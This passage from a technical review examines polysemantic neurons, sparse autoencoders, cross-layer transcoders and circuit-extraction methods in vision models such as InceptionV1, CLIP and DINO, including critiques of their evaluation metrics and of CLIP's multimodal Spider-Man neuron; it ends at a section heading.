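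Cammarata makes his largest claims about language models, where the same difficulty arises. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

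inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, avoided judging meanings and counted how many neurons a language model must keep on each token, roughly a word, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of one prediction could be extremely long.

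### Tests that would separate the explanations

Most of the photographs that activate 4e:55 do not show whether it responds to a V shape or to cats and cars, because those with pointed shapes also contain cats, cars or something that resembles them. The nose of a bullet train is smooth and shiny, like the front of a car, and a fox has fur and whiskers, like a cat. Flames are better evidence for the V shape because they have neither fur nor bodywork. An experiment that varied shape and object independently would test the two explanations, since they predict different results.

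| Test | Superposition | One shared shape | Recursive generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drawn V with no object | Weak response | Strong response | Some response |
| A cat with a rounded face | Strong response | Weak response | Some response |
| Order of learning | Cats and cars in any order | V shapes throughout | V shapes first, then cats and cars |

The drawn shapes could follow the method of *Curve Detectors*. Vs of different widths, angles and colours would show how selective the neuron is, and a comparison with ordinary cat photographs would show how much of its response the shape explains. If a drawn V produces a tenth of the activation that a cat does, "V-shape neuron" is a poor name. In that paper, Cammarata and his co-authors examined photographs at every level of activation and concluded that any second function of the curve neurons would have to be rare. Researchers would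 need to examine 4e:55 in the same way before they could say that V shapes account for its weak responses as well as its strong ones.

Researchers could get images of cats without a V by using photographs of round-faced breeds or by warping a photograph until the chin and ears are rounded. Warping may itself affect the neuron's response, so they would also need a control image distorted to the same degree with the V intact. Cat legs should be tested separately, since it isn't obvious why they would count as a V. A line drawing of a cat would also be useful because it keeps the contour but removes the fur. If the contour is enough to activate the neuron, it should respond to the drawing as well as to a photograph.

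Recursive generalisation is hard to refute with the first two tests, because almost any intermediate result fits it. The order of learning is a stronger test, which researchers can run by retraining the network and saving copies during training. Cammarata tracked the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find in retrained copies of the original architecture, and reports that they came to respond to related things in ways that made sense.

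Tracing the neuron's inputs can also provide evidence. *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into purer "virtual" neurons according to the circuits that activate it, and reports that this works better than splitting it by activations alone. Cats and cars might well activate 4e:55 through different circuits, but that would not prove they are different concepts to the network, because left-facing and right-facing dog heads also activate their shared neuron through different circuits. Finding that the same contour neurons drive both the cat and the car responses would be more informative, and would favour the V-shape explanation.

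### Splitting neurons with a sparse autoencoder

Another approach is to let an algorithm find the features. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the five earliest layers of the network, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as the neurons they covered. An SAE approximates the activations *x* at one position as

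*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is how active that feature is. Training penalises the total activation, which pushes most of the *f* values to zero. Gorton examined images from ten evenly spaced levels of each feature's activation, because the top images alone can make a feature look purer than it is.

One early neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Another, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. The curve features that fill gaps in the known family are closely related to the curves at angles on either side, so they are not clear evidence that unrelated concepts share neurons.

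The "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, is a harder case for the idea of one concept per neuron. The SAE divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double feature fell, while that of each single-orientation feature rose.

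That supports the suspicion, but an SAE may divide a neuron simply because its triggers seldom appear together, since the sparsity penalty favours descriptions in which few features are active at once. It could split a neuron that really detects V shapes into "pointed cat" and "pointed car". The same reservation applies to 4e:55. To learn whether the network uses the distinction, researchers would have to change each feature separately and see whether later layers respond differently. Gorton presents the results as examples rather than a systematic survey, and the detailed analysis stops well before layer 4e.

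### Scoring neurons for polysemanticity

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace hand-picked examples with a score for every neuron. They studied the last two stages of ResNet-50, a CNN trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them to CLIP vectors and grouped them into two to five clusters. They then measured how well separated the clusters were (*S*), how closely they matched the images' class labels (*Q*), and how much better the best text description fitted each cluster than the second best (*D*).

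Any of these measures can be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore recomputed each one on randomised data and expressed the real value as a number of standard deviations *z* above the random average. They then converted *z* to 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which is 0.5 at chance and approaches 1 for strong results. The index multiplies the three converted values, so a neuron at chance on all of them scores 0.125. The median score in the final stage was above the 75th percentile of the stage before.

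The calibration of *S* is flawed. It randomises the data by rotating all the CLIP vectors together, but a rotation leaves the distances between vectors unchanged. The clusters should therefore be exactly as well separated as before, so the comparison cannot show whether they are real. The other two measures have sounder comparisons, but both depend on class labels or on things that have names. A late neuron that responds to dog faces and car wheels will score more easily on them than an earlier neuron that responds to two unnamed textures. This may partly explain the rise with depth. Rankings of individual neurons are also unstable, since replacing the text encoder gave values of *D* that correlated with the original ones at only about 0.21.

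Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by replacing the patch that activated each one most. A patch from the same cluster raised activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch from another of the neuron's clusters lowered it. The increase shows that the clusters capture something the neuron responds to. The decrease is odd for a neuron that supposedly responds to both clusters, and suggests that the surrounding image matters or that one cluster activates the neuron much more than the other.

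The index would probably give 4e:55 a high score whether the cause is superposition or a shape that cat faces and car fronts share. CLIP would place the two kinds of patches in separate clusters, the clusters would match different class labels, and each would have an obvious name. None of the three measures tests whether the patches also share a contour, so the index can be used to find neurons worth investigating but can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

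### Neurons in transformers

The answer may differ between parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the running sum of vectors that passes from layer to layer, where the need for compression is greatest. She doubts that it also occurs among the neurons inside each MLP, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Her argument concerns transformers in general, and whether it holds for CLIP or DINO has not been settled. If it does, researchers could look for a cat concept directly among the MLP neurons, but would still need a method such as an SAE to find it in the running sum.

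## How concept circuits are extracted and tested

Olah's team traced the car and dog circuits of InceptionV1 by hand, naming neurons one at a time and reading the weights between them. Nobody could do this for every concept in a large network, and a transformer has no fixed grid of weights to read. Researchers have since written algorithms that choose the neurons or features for a circuit and measure how strongly each one influences the next. The results look much like the hand-drawn diagrams, with colours leading to parts and parts to objects. Experiments are needed to show whether such a diagram describes the network's computation, and those done so far vary a good deal in strictness.

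### Muting one neuron at a time

*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes a method for finding the concepts that a network detects in a single image. The method selects every neuron whose activation for this image is in the top 1% of its activations over the whole dataset. Each of these "root" neurons starts a separate circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

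To find out where a root neuron's information goes, they mute the neuron (set it to zero) and recompute the next layer. Let *s* be the muted neuron and *t* a neuron in the next layer. If *t* has the activation *a* normally and *a*′ without *s*, the drop is

Δ(*s* → *t*) = max(0, *a* − *a*′)

The Neuron Sensitivity Score is this drop as a share of all the drops in the next layer:

*NS*(*s* → *t*) = Δ(*s* → *t*) / Σ Δ(*s* → *u*)

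where the sum runs over every neuron *u* in that layer. If *t* becomes more active without *s*, its score is zero. These circuits therefore leave out inhibition, such as the negative weights between the two pathways of the dog circuit.

A neuron can depend strongly on another neuron without representing anything related to it. Kwon and colleagues therefore also compare the images that activate the two neurons most. If *T*(*s*) is the set of images that activate *s* most and *T*(*t*) is the corresponding set for *t*, the Semantic Flow Score is the share of the first set that also belongs to the second:

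*SF*(*s* → *t*) = |*T*(*s*) ∩ *T*(*t*)| / |*T*(*s*)|

The table gives an invented example in which *s* responds to wheels, the next layer has four neurons, and each set contains ten images.

| Neuron in the next layer | Normal activation | Without the wheel neuron | Drop | Sensitivity | Shared images | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Red patch | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
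| Road | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dog's head | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A connection has to pass a separate threshold for each score. Kwon and colleagues set the sensitivity threshold using a method from extreme-value statistics that fits a curve to the highest scores and picks out the exceptional ones. The overlap threshold is the average overlap score across the next layer, which is 0.225 in this example. With a sensitivity threshold of 0.15, only the car neuron passes both. The red-patch neuron depends on the wheel neuron but shares none of its images, while the road neuron shares half of them but barely depends on it. The car neuron then joins the circuit and becomes the next source, and the procedure repeats layer by layer until no connection passes.

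One of the resulting circuits, for a photograph of a peacock, begins with a neuron for broad blue tones, continues through neurons for blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ends with one for blue patterns on decorative objects. Because the procedure starts from neurons that the image activates and doesn't use a class, it can also find concepts that several classes share. Kwon and colleagues found a common wheel circuit for tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

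The overlap score measures correlation, which can mislead. Wheels usually appear on roads, so a wheel neuron and a road neuron will share many of their top images even if neither affects the other. The sensitivity score is then the only safeguard, and it comes from a single image.

The overlap score can also remove real connections. Suppose a later neuron responds to both photographed and drawn wheels, with separate inputs for each. ImageNet consists of photographs, so the later neuron's top ten images will probably all be photographs. They may include none of the images that most activate the input for drawn wheels. The procedure would then drop that input, even if the later neuron depends on it completely for drawings. This method therefore has difficulty tracing neurons that respond to several alternatives, which are the neurons most likely to link different styles.

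### What happens when the circuits are removed

Kwon and colleagues tested their circuits on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and four CNNs. In ResNet-50, zeroing the neurons in the circuits lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of neurons lowered it only to 15.66 when they were chosen at random and to 16.12 when they came from outside the circuits. Over the four networks, the average drop was about 8.6 for the circuits and 2.4 for random neurons. Zeroing the circuits had the smallest effect in MobileNetV3, where the logit fell from 17.34 to 12.95.

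For transformers, they measured accuracy instead, because these networks rescale their activations, which can hide a change in the logits. Zeroing the circuits lowered the average accuracy of three models from 73.57% to 39.72%, while zeroing random neurons left it at 72.76%. CLIP's accuracy fell from 62.19% to 23.78%. The accuracy of a transformer trained on labels fell less, from 76.61% to 58.47%.

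These large effects show that the networks depend on the neurons in the circuits. However, random neurons are a weak comparison. Many are already close to zero, so zeroing them changes little, whereas the procedure starts from the neurons that respond most strongly to the image. A fairer comparison would zero equally active neurons that the procedure had rejected. The experiment also never runs the network on the circuits alone, so it doesn't show that they are enough to produce the answer.

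Kwon and colleagues tested the connections separately in the last block of ResNet-50. They removed connections in order of sensitivity score, highest first, and then added them back in the same order. Performance fell and recovered as expected. A rival method that ranks connections by gradients gave slightly steeper curves, so it was somewhat better at finding the connections that matter most for the class. But that method produces a single circuit tied to the class label and can't separate the flags from the clock.

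Loosening the sensitivity threshold added neurons to the circuits but made little difference to the drop in logits. Kwon and colleagues suspect that only a small part of the network is active for any one image and that the extra neurons are redundant. They also acknowledge that a strict threshold can split one concept across several circuits, so 17 circuits may represent fewer than 17 concepts.

They also showed the diagrams to 33 people, more than 90% of whom found the connections appropriate. Relevance to the image scored lowest, at 3.65 out of 5, possibly because some circuits represent the background. Such circuits can still be useful, and Kwon and colleagues used theirs to examine why ResNet-50 labelled a schipperke, a breed of dog, a soccer ball. A study like this measures how sensible the connections look to people, which could differ from how much the network uses them.

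### Concepts as clusters of image regions

In the same study, 70% of participants thought the granular circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than an earlier method, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024). To find the concepts for a whole class, VCC divides many images of that class into regions where the network's activations are similar, then groups similar regions from different images. The centre of each group is a concept, which may involve any number of neurons.

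To connect an earlier concept to a later one, the method trains a linear classifier to find the earlier concept's direction in its layer. For each image region that belongs to the later concept, it then uses gradients to estimate how a small push in that direction would change the later layer. The strength of the connection is the share of regions for which the push would move the later layer closer to the later concept. If that happens for eight regions out of ten, the strength is 0.8, regardless of the size of the effect.

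For the class "tow truck" in VGG16, an older CNN, wheels and patches of asphalt combine into a concept of a wheel on the road. Kowal and colleagues also found that, in three networks, the number of concepts for a class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through. It fell to about two in the last layer, usually one for the object and one for the background. Suppressing these concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, which is evidence that the networks use them. The evidence for the connections between concepts is correlational. Concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to produce higher logits for it when the network was given only their image regions.

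### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

A granular circuit that passes through a neuron like 4e:55 is no easier to interpret than the neuron itself. A sparse autoencoder can split one layer's activations into features, but it doesn't show how those features produce the features in the next layer. A transcoder comes closer to showing this because it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

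Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained CLTs on CLIP, on DINO and on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels. If *x*(*l*) is the input to the MLP in layer *l*, the CLT computes

*z*(*l*) = φ(*E*(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = *D*(1, *l*) *z*(1) + *D*(2, *l*) *z*(2) + … + *D*(*l*, *l*) *z*(*l*)

The encoder *E*(*l*) is a matrix that turns the input into one number per feature. The function φ sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, which leaves a short list *z*(*l*) of active features. Each decoder *D*(*k*, *l*) turns the features of layer *k* into a contribution to the MLP output of layer *l*, and *ŷ*(*l*) is the sum of these contributions. Training brings *ŷ*(*l*) close to the real MLP output in every layer while penalising active features.

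CLT features can contribute to later layers, which keeps the circuits small. If "yellow" matters in six successive layers, a transcoder that works on one layer at a time will tend to learn it six times and put six nodes in the diagram. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a CLT can represent it once, as an early feature that helps account for the later layers' outputs.

The CLT reproduced CLIP's outputs better when it had more features, or when more of them were active at once, but its features were then less specific to one concept. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues chose 6,144 features and a sparsity setting of 35.

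#### Reading connections from the weights

The CLT's weights are the same for every image, so Chen and colleagues can read connections from them directly. Each feature *s* has a decoder vector *d*(*s*, *l*) for every layer it writes to, and each feature *t* has an encoder vector *e*(*t*), which determines what activates it. The global weight from *s* to *t* is

*w*(*s* → *t*) = [Σ *d*(*s*, *l*)] · *e*(*t*)

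where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. The transformer's running sum carries forward whatever *s* adds to it, so a large positive weight means that *s* pushes the running sum in a direction that activates *t*.

The difficulty is that thousands of features share the running sum, and two of them can have a large weight although they are almost never active together. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weight by the frequency with which both are active:

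*ŵ*(*s* → *t*) = *P*(*s* and *t* both active) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Suppose a snout feature has a weight of 2.0 to a bus feature, but the two are active together in only 1% of cases. A wheel feature has a weight of 0.5 to the bus feature and is active with it in 20% of cases. The corrected weights are 0.02 for the snout and 0.10 for the wheel, so the wheel now ranks above the snout.

The global circuit's corrected weights depend on the images used to count how often features occur together, so Chen and colleagues' description of the circuit as independent of the input is true only of the raw weights. If the images are all photographs, a connection that operates only in drawings will get a corrected weight close to zero, however large its raw weight.

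#### Removing ten concepts

To test the global circuits, Chen and colleagues chose 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they took the ten earlier concepts with the largest corrected weights, set each to its average value, and then measured accuracy. They repeated the test with random concepts, with the ten concepts that had the largest raw weights, and with the ten that co-activated most often.

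| Model | Original accuracy | Random concepts | Raw weight only | Co-activation only | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Label-trained transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The most useful comparison is with co-activation, because features that are often active together with the class are likely to matter to its classification. Removing those features reduced CLIP's performance by only 0.10, while removing features chosen by the corrected weights reduced it by 0.38. This means the weights contain information about the computation that co-activation alone does not.

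The result is much weaker for DINO. Removing its ten strongest concepts lowered accuracy by 0.14, compared with 0.09 for removing the ten with the largest raw weights. Random ablation raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths in this table mean little. DINO may spread its evidence for a class over more than ten features, or the CLT may describe DINO less well, and this test can't distinguish these explanations.

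### A school bus, from colours to object

The global circuit describes what the model tends to do. For a single image, Chen and colleagues estimate how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × ∂*a*(*t*)/∂*a*(*s*)

The estimated contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the rate at which *t* changes with *s*. If *s* has an activation of 2.0 and *t* rises by 0.3 for each unit of *s*, the contribution is 0.6. This estimates how far *t* would fall without *s*, without having to mute thousands of features one by one. The estimate is exact only if *t* changes linearly with *s*. If losing 0.6 takes *t* below its threshold, *t* drops to zero, and the true effect is larger than the estimate.

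A transformer computes these values for every patch of the image, so a diagram showing all of them would be enormous. Chen and colleagues sum each feature's contributions over all patches, then keep the features that contribute most to the class's logit and the strongest connections among them.

For a photograph of a school bus, the circuit extracted from CLIP starts with colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid". Later layers add parts, including "wheels" and "windows", and then "working vehicle" and "school bus". In InceptionV1's car circuit, windows and wheels also come just before the vehicle, and the circuit specifies that the windows are above the wheels. The CLIP circuit lacks this detail because summing over patches discards position. It shows that wheels and windows both contributed, but not whether CLIP used their arrangement.

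The same three researchers, with Mengmeng Ma, produced another school-bus circuit by a different method in *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of CLIP and name its features automatically by matching them to a list of concepts. To test a connection, they set one concept to zero, rebuild the layer's activations without it, run the next layer and measure which concepts there become weaker. This is slower than using gradients but measures the drop directly.

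*Inside the Visual Mind* pairs a list of 16,000 visual concepts with 64,000 images chosen to cover them. Li and colleagues organised the list into levels borrowed from neuroscience: primitives such as colours and edges, then textures and shapes, then objects and parts, and finally scenes. Their circuit runs from "yellow", "green" and "gray" through "grid" and "round" to "vehicle", "lights" and "sign", and ends with "bus", "stop sign", "flashing lights" and "school".

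Both circuits progress from colours to parts to objects, but they share few labels. Some of the difference may come from the photographs and some from the naming, since Chen and colleagues named each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. For now, the general progression seems more dependable than any particular node.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores are standard for checking whether a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour. Let *m* be some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit for "school bus". *G* stands for the full set of features, *C* for the circuit, and ∅ for an empty circuit in which every feature has been ablated. The faithfulness of the circuit is

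*F*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m*(*C*) is the result with every feature outside the circuit set to its average value. Suppose that the logit is 12 with all features and 2 with none. If it is 9 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (9 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.7, so the circuit reproduces 70% of the behaviour.

Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. If the logit is 4 with only the circuit removed, completeness is (4 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 0.2. A low value is better here because it means the rest of the model can do little without the circuit. A circuit could have perfect faithfulness and still have poor completeness if the rest of the model contains a second route to the same answer.

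Chen and colleagues compared CLT circuits with circuits made from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, keeping the dictionary size and sparsity equal. They again used 50 ImageNet classes and varied the number of nodes. The CLT circuits scored better on both measures for all three models. For CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness.

The size of that advantage depends on how well the SAE circuits are built. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained SAEs on the running sum after every layer of three transformers and used gradients to estimate the connections between layers. They started with the last-layer features that matter most for the class, then worked backwards, choosing features in each earlier layer by the strength of their connections to those already chosen. Gradients in vision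 transformers are noisy, so they applied a correction. For CLIP, the correction alone raised faithfulness from 52.2% to 82.3%. That gain is larger than the advantage Chen and colleagues report for CLTs, so a fair comparison of CLTs and SAEs needs equally good gradients for both.

With the correction, faithfulness averaged across circuit sizes was 94.1% for a label-trained transformer and 85.1% for DINOv2, the successor to DINO. Circuits of random features averaged about 30%, and circuits of well-chosen neurons averaged 61.4% and 42.8% on the same two models. Features therefore gave a much more compact account than neurons did.

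The completeness scores are less informative because the models break easily when they lose many features, whichever ones they are. Removing the chosen circuits left less than 1% of the behaviour on average, but removing random features left only 10 to 22%. A good completeness score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for a random circuit.

Kim and colleagues also measured whether ablating the features in one layer of a circuit weakens the circuit's features in later layers, as it should if the connections are correct. In the label-trained transformer, later features lost 54.5% of their activation on average, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. This difference is clear but much smaller than the difference in faithfulness, which suggests that the researchers identified the important features more reliably than the connections between them.

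One of their circuits shows how the label-trained transformer recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominate the first six layers, followed by features for round shapes and then for round fruits. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in the tenth layer. They also traced a curve detector back through line detectors to features for colour contrast, much as earlier researchers had done in InceptionV1. So a transformer can develop a similar sequence of features without a CNN's filters.

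### What the substitute network leaves out

A circuit extracted from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes the original model only as far as the CLT behaves like it. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* by replacing CLIP's MLPs with a CLT and running the model. Their CLTs reproduced roughly 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs, but small errors in one layer become part of the input to the next.

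Replacing CLIP's MLPs with the CLT in all 12 layers and for every token lowered accuracy from 61.65% to 51.12% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 80.42% to 68.90% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Accuracy did not fall when the CLT replaced the MLPs in only the last five layers, or in all 12 layers for the class token alone. The class-token test is easier, because the patch tokens still go through the original MLPs and pass their results on.

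The loss therefore comes mainly from patches in the early layers, where the model detects colours, textures and simple shapes. Chen and colleagues trained their own CLTs with different settings, so these figures don't apply directly to theirs. Still, the first steps of a circuit such as the one for the school bus are probably less certain than the last ones.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also compared CLTs with transcoders that work on one layer at a time. The single-layer transcoders did slightly better in the hardest test, scoring 53.89% on CIFAR-100. A CLT is thus no better as a substitute, but it has the advantage of showing how much each earlier layer contributed to a later one. For the class token, these contributions came from many layers, while a patch's output depended mostly on features from the same layer.

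All of these CLTs replace the MLPs but not attention, which is the only step where a wheel patch can influence a window patch or the class token. The formula for a single image can include some of this influence, because the gradient from one feature to another passes through the attention layers. An edge from "wheels" to "school bus" may therefore reflect a real effect of attention, but the diagram doesn't show which part of the attention layer moved the information or why it selected the wheel. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and the residual replacement model has the same one. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for circuits among the connections of the original transformers, including CLIP, rather than in a substitute network.

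### Readable features in untrained networks

Every node in these diagrams also needs a name, and the names are less well supported than the ablation results. Chen and colleagues name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. If those images all show wheels, "wheels" is a reasonable label, but, as with 4e:55, it may not fit the images that activate the feature more weakly. Kim and colleagues had people label 6,600 features and cross-checked the results, but still describe the process as subjective.

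*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared established automatic measures of how interpretable the features of vision SAEs are. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a new one the researchers adapted. A high score on one of them is therefore weak evidence that people would agree on what a feature means.

Readable features may not come from anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with their normal weights and with random ones. A second language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In the larger models, random and trained networks often had similar scores. Random weights can preserve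 patterns already in the input, and an SAE will find them.

The features in the random networks did differ in kind. They mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, and they did not become more complex in later layers, whereas features in trained networks did. If vision models behave the same way, an untrained transformer might well contain readable features for blue or a grid, because these are present in the pixels, but probably none for school buses. The early nodes of a circuit would then be poor evidence that the model had learned anything, even if their labels were perfectly accurate.

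Errors can come from the SAE as well as the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but kept part of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three out of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations well without finding the features that the network uses.

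Ablation partly answers these doubts. Removing ten concepts cuts CLIP's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.22, so the trained model depends on something that was removed, whether or not the concepts are labelled correctly. But the same result would follow if the feature labelled "wheels" responded to dark circles or to the lower edges of vehicles. To check the label, researchers would have to show the model wheels without vehicles and vehicles without visible wheels, and see which activate the feature. It would also help to train a CLT on a vision transformer with random weights and extract a school-bus circuit in the same way. Any nodes that also appeared in that circuit could not count as evidence of what the trained model had learned about buses.

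## How one concept responds to photographs, drawings and written words

Neuron 244, near the end of one CLIP model, responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Gabriel Goh and his colleagues at OpenAI described it in 2021 and called neurons like it multimodal, because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and text. By contrast, InceptionV1's neuron for people's faces barely responds to drawn faces or to text.

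In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar finding in the human brain, a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The CLIP model with the Spider-Man neuron is a CNN, an enlarged ResNet-50, whereas the later studies of written words in this section use transformers.

### What activates the Spider-Man neuron

Goh's team relied mainly on two methods. They searched a dataset for the images that activate each neuron most, and they used feature visualisation. Ordinary feature visualisation works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of image, because it tends to mix them into one meaningless picture or to show only one of them. The team therefore developed a version that steers the picture towards a chosen theme, such as text or faces. They trained a linear probe on an early layer to recognise images of that theme, then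 searched for the image *x* that maximises

*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

In this formula, *g*(*x*) is the early layer's activations, *f* computes the neuron's activation from them, ∇*f* is the gradient of *f*, *w* contains the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is larger for images that activate the neuron, and the second is larger when early activations both fit the theme and raise the neuron's value. With faces as the theme, the images produced for emotion neurons showed smiling, crying or shocked faces. The team also made images of written English words and recorded which words activated each neuron most.

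As with the curve neurons, the team also checked weaker activations. They took about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees and labelled them without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from people's ethnicity. The team checked only a few neurons this way and did not check the Spider-Man neuron, so its weaker activations could come from things other than Spider-Man.

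It is also unclear how many concepts have their own neuron. In a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, OpenAI could interpret 76%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated concepts, and 6% had no clear interpretation. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it recognises and instead represents them with a combination of related neurons. The model could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and suspected that a direction across many neurons represents it.

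### Why captions connect pictures with words

CLIP's training leads it to represent very different images in similar ways. A film still, a comic panel and a photograph of a toy may all have captions that mention Spider-Man. Training pulls each image's vector towards its caption's vector, which also pulls the three image vectors towards one another. It also helps link written words to the concept, since the caption of a poster or book cover often repeats the words on it.

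OpenAI also points out that networks trained on text usually learn features for broad topics. If the text half of CLIP has such features, the image half must build equivalents for their vectors to match. This would explain why the neurons respond to associations as well as names. For example, one neuron for the colour yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon". The team found similar features in an experimental version of CLIP that learned to predict captions instead of matching them, so the matching step doesn't seem to be essential.

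Captions may not be essential either. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested models from the DINO family, which learn without captions or labels. They placed 1,481 words and names on 96 photographs that contained no text. For each word, they took the model's vector for each photograph with the word on it and subtracted the vector for the same photograph with the lettering scrambled. They averaged these differences over the photographs, then subtracted the average over all words. This gave them a direction for each word, and they checked which words had similar directions.

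In the two largest DINOv3 models, the capital was among the ten nearest words for 60% of country names, compared with 55% in a CLIP model and 0% in the largest DINOv2 model. Brands from the same industry were also close together in both DINOv3 models, about as close as in CLIP. CLIP was better at matching synonyms (20%, against 10% for the better DINOv3 model). The researchers controlled for spelling, so words that look alike can't explain the grouping. The direction for a written word also tended to align with the direction for photographs of the object it names.

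Photographs often show words beside the things they refer to, such as a maker's name on a car, and the models may have learned the connection from these. Learning it seems to require a large model, because the smallest DINOv3 model that Gjølbye and colleagues tested found none of the capitals. Models probably learn what words mean faster from captions, but a link between a written word and a pictured object does not prove that a model learned from captions.

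### One neuron fed by several pathways

The Spider-Man neuron could respond to photographs, drawings and words in two ways. All three might activate largely the same features from an early layer onwards, or each might activate its own features until a late neuron combines them through positive weights. InceptionV1's dog-head neuron works the second way for left-facing and right-facing heads.

One can't tell which of these is happening by looking only at the late neuron. If the pathways are separate, only the late layers represent Spider-Man as one concept. The model can then fail on drawings while still recognising photographs, and researchers can remove one pathway and leave the others working. A circuit traced from photographs would also reveal little about how the model recognises a drawing.

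The evidence favours separate pathways for written words and objects. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) placed a wrong class name on each photograph and trained two probes on the class token at every layer of CLIP transformers, one to predict the object and the other to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply, to more than 99% at the last layer. The two curves would probably be more similar if the model processed words and objects in the same way. However, the probes only test the class token, and the patches that contain the letters may carry the information much earlier.

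Photographs and drawings probably share more processing with each other than with written words, starting with the curve detectors but excluding the features for fur texture. To measure the overlap, researchers could extract one circuit using photographs of cats and another using drawings of cats, then remove each in turn and test the model on both kinds of picture. If removing the photograph circuit hurt performance on drawings as much as on photographs, that would be good evidence of a common pathway.

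### From photograph to line drawing

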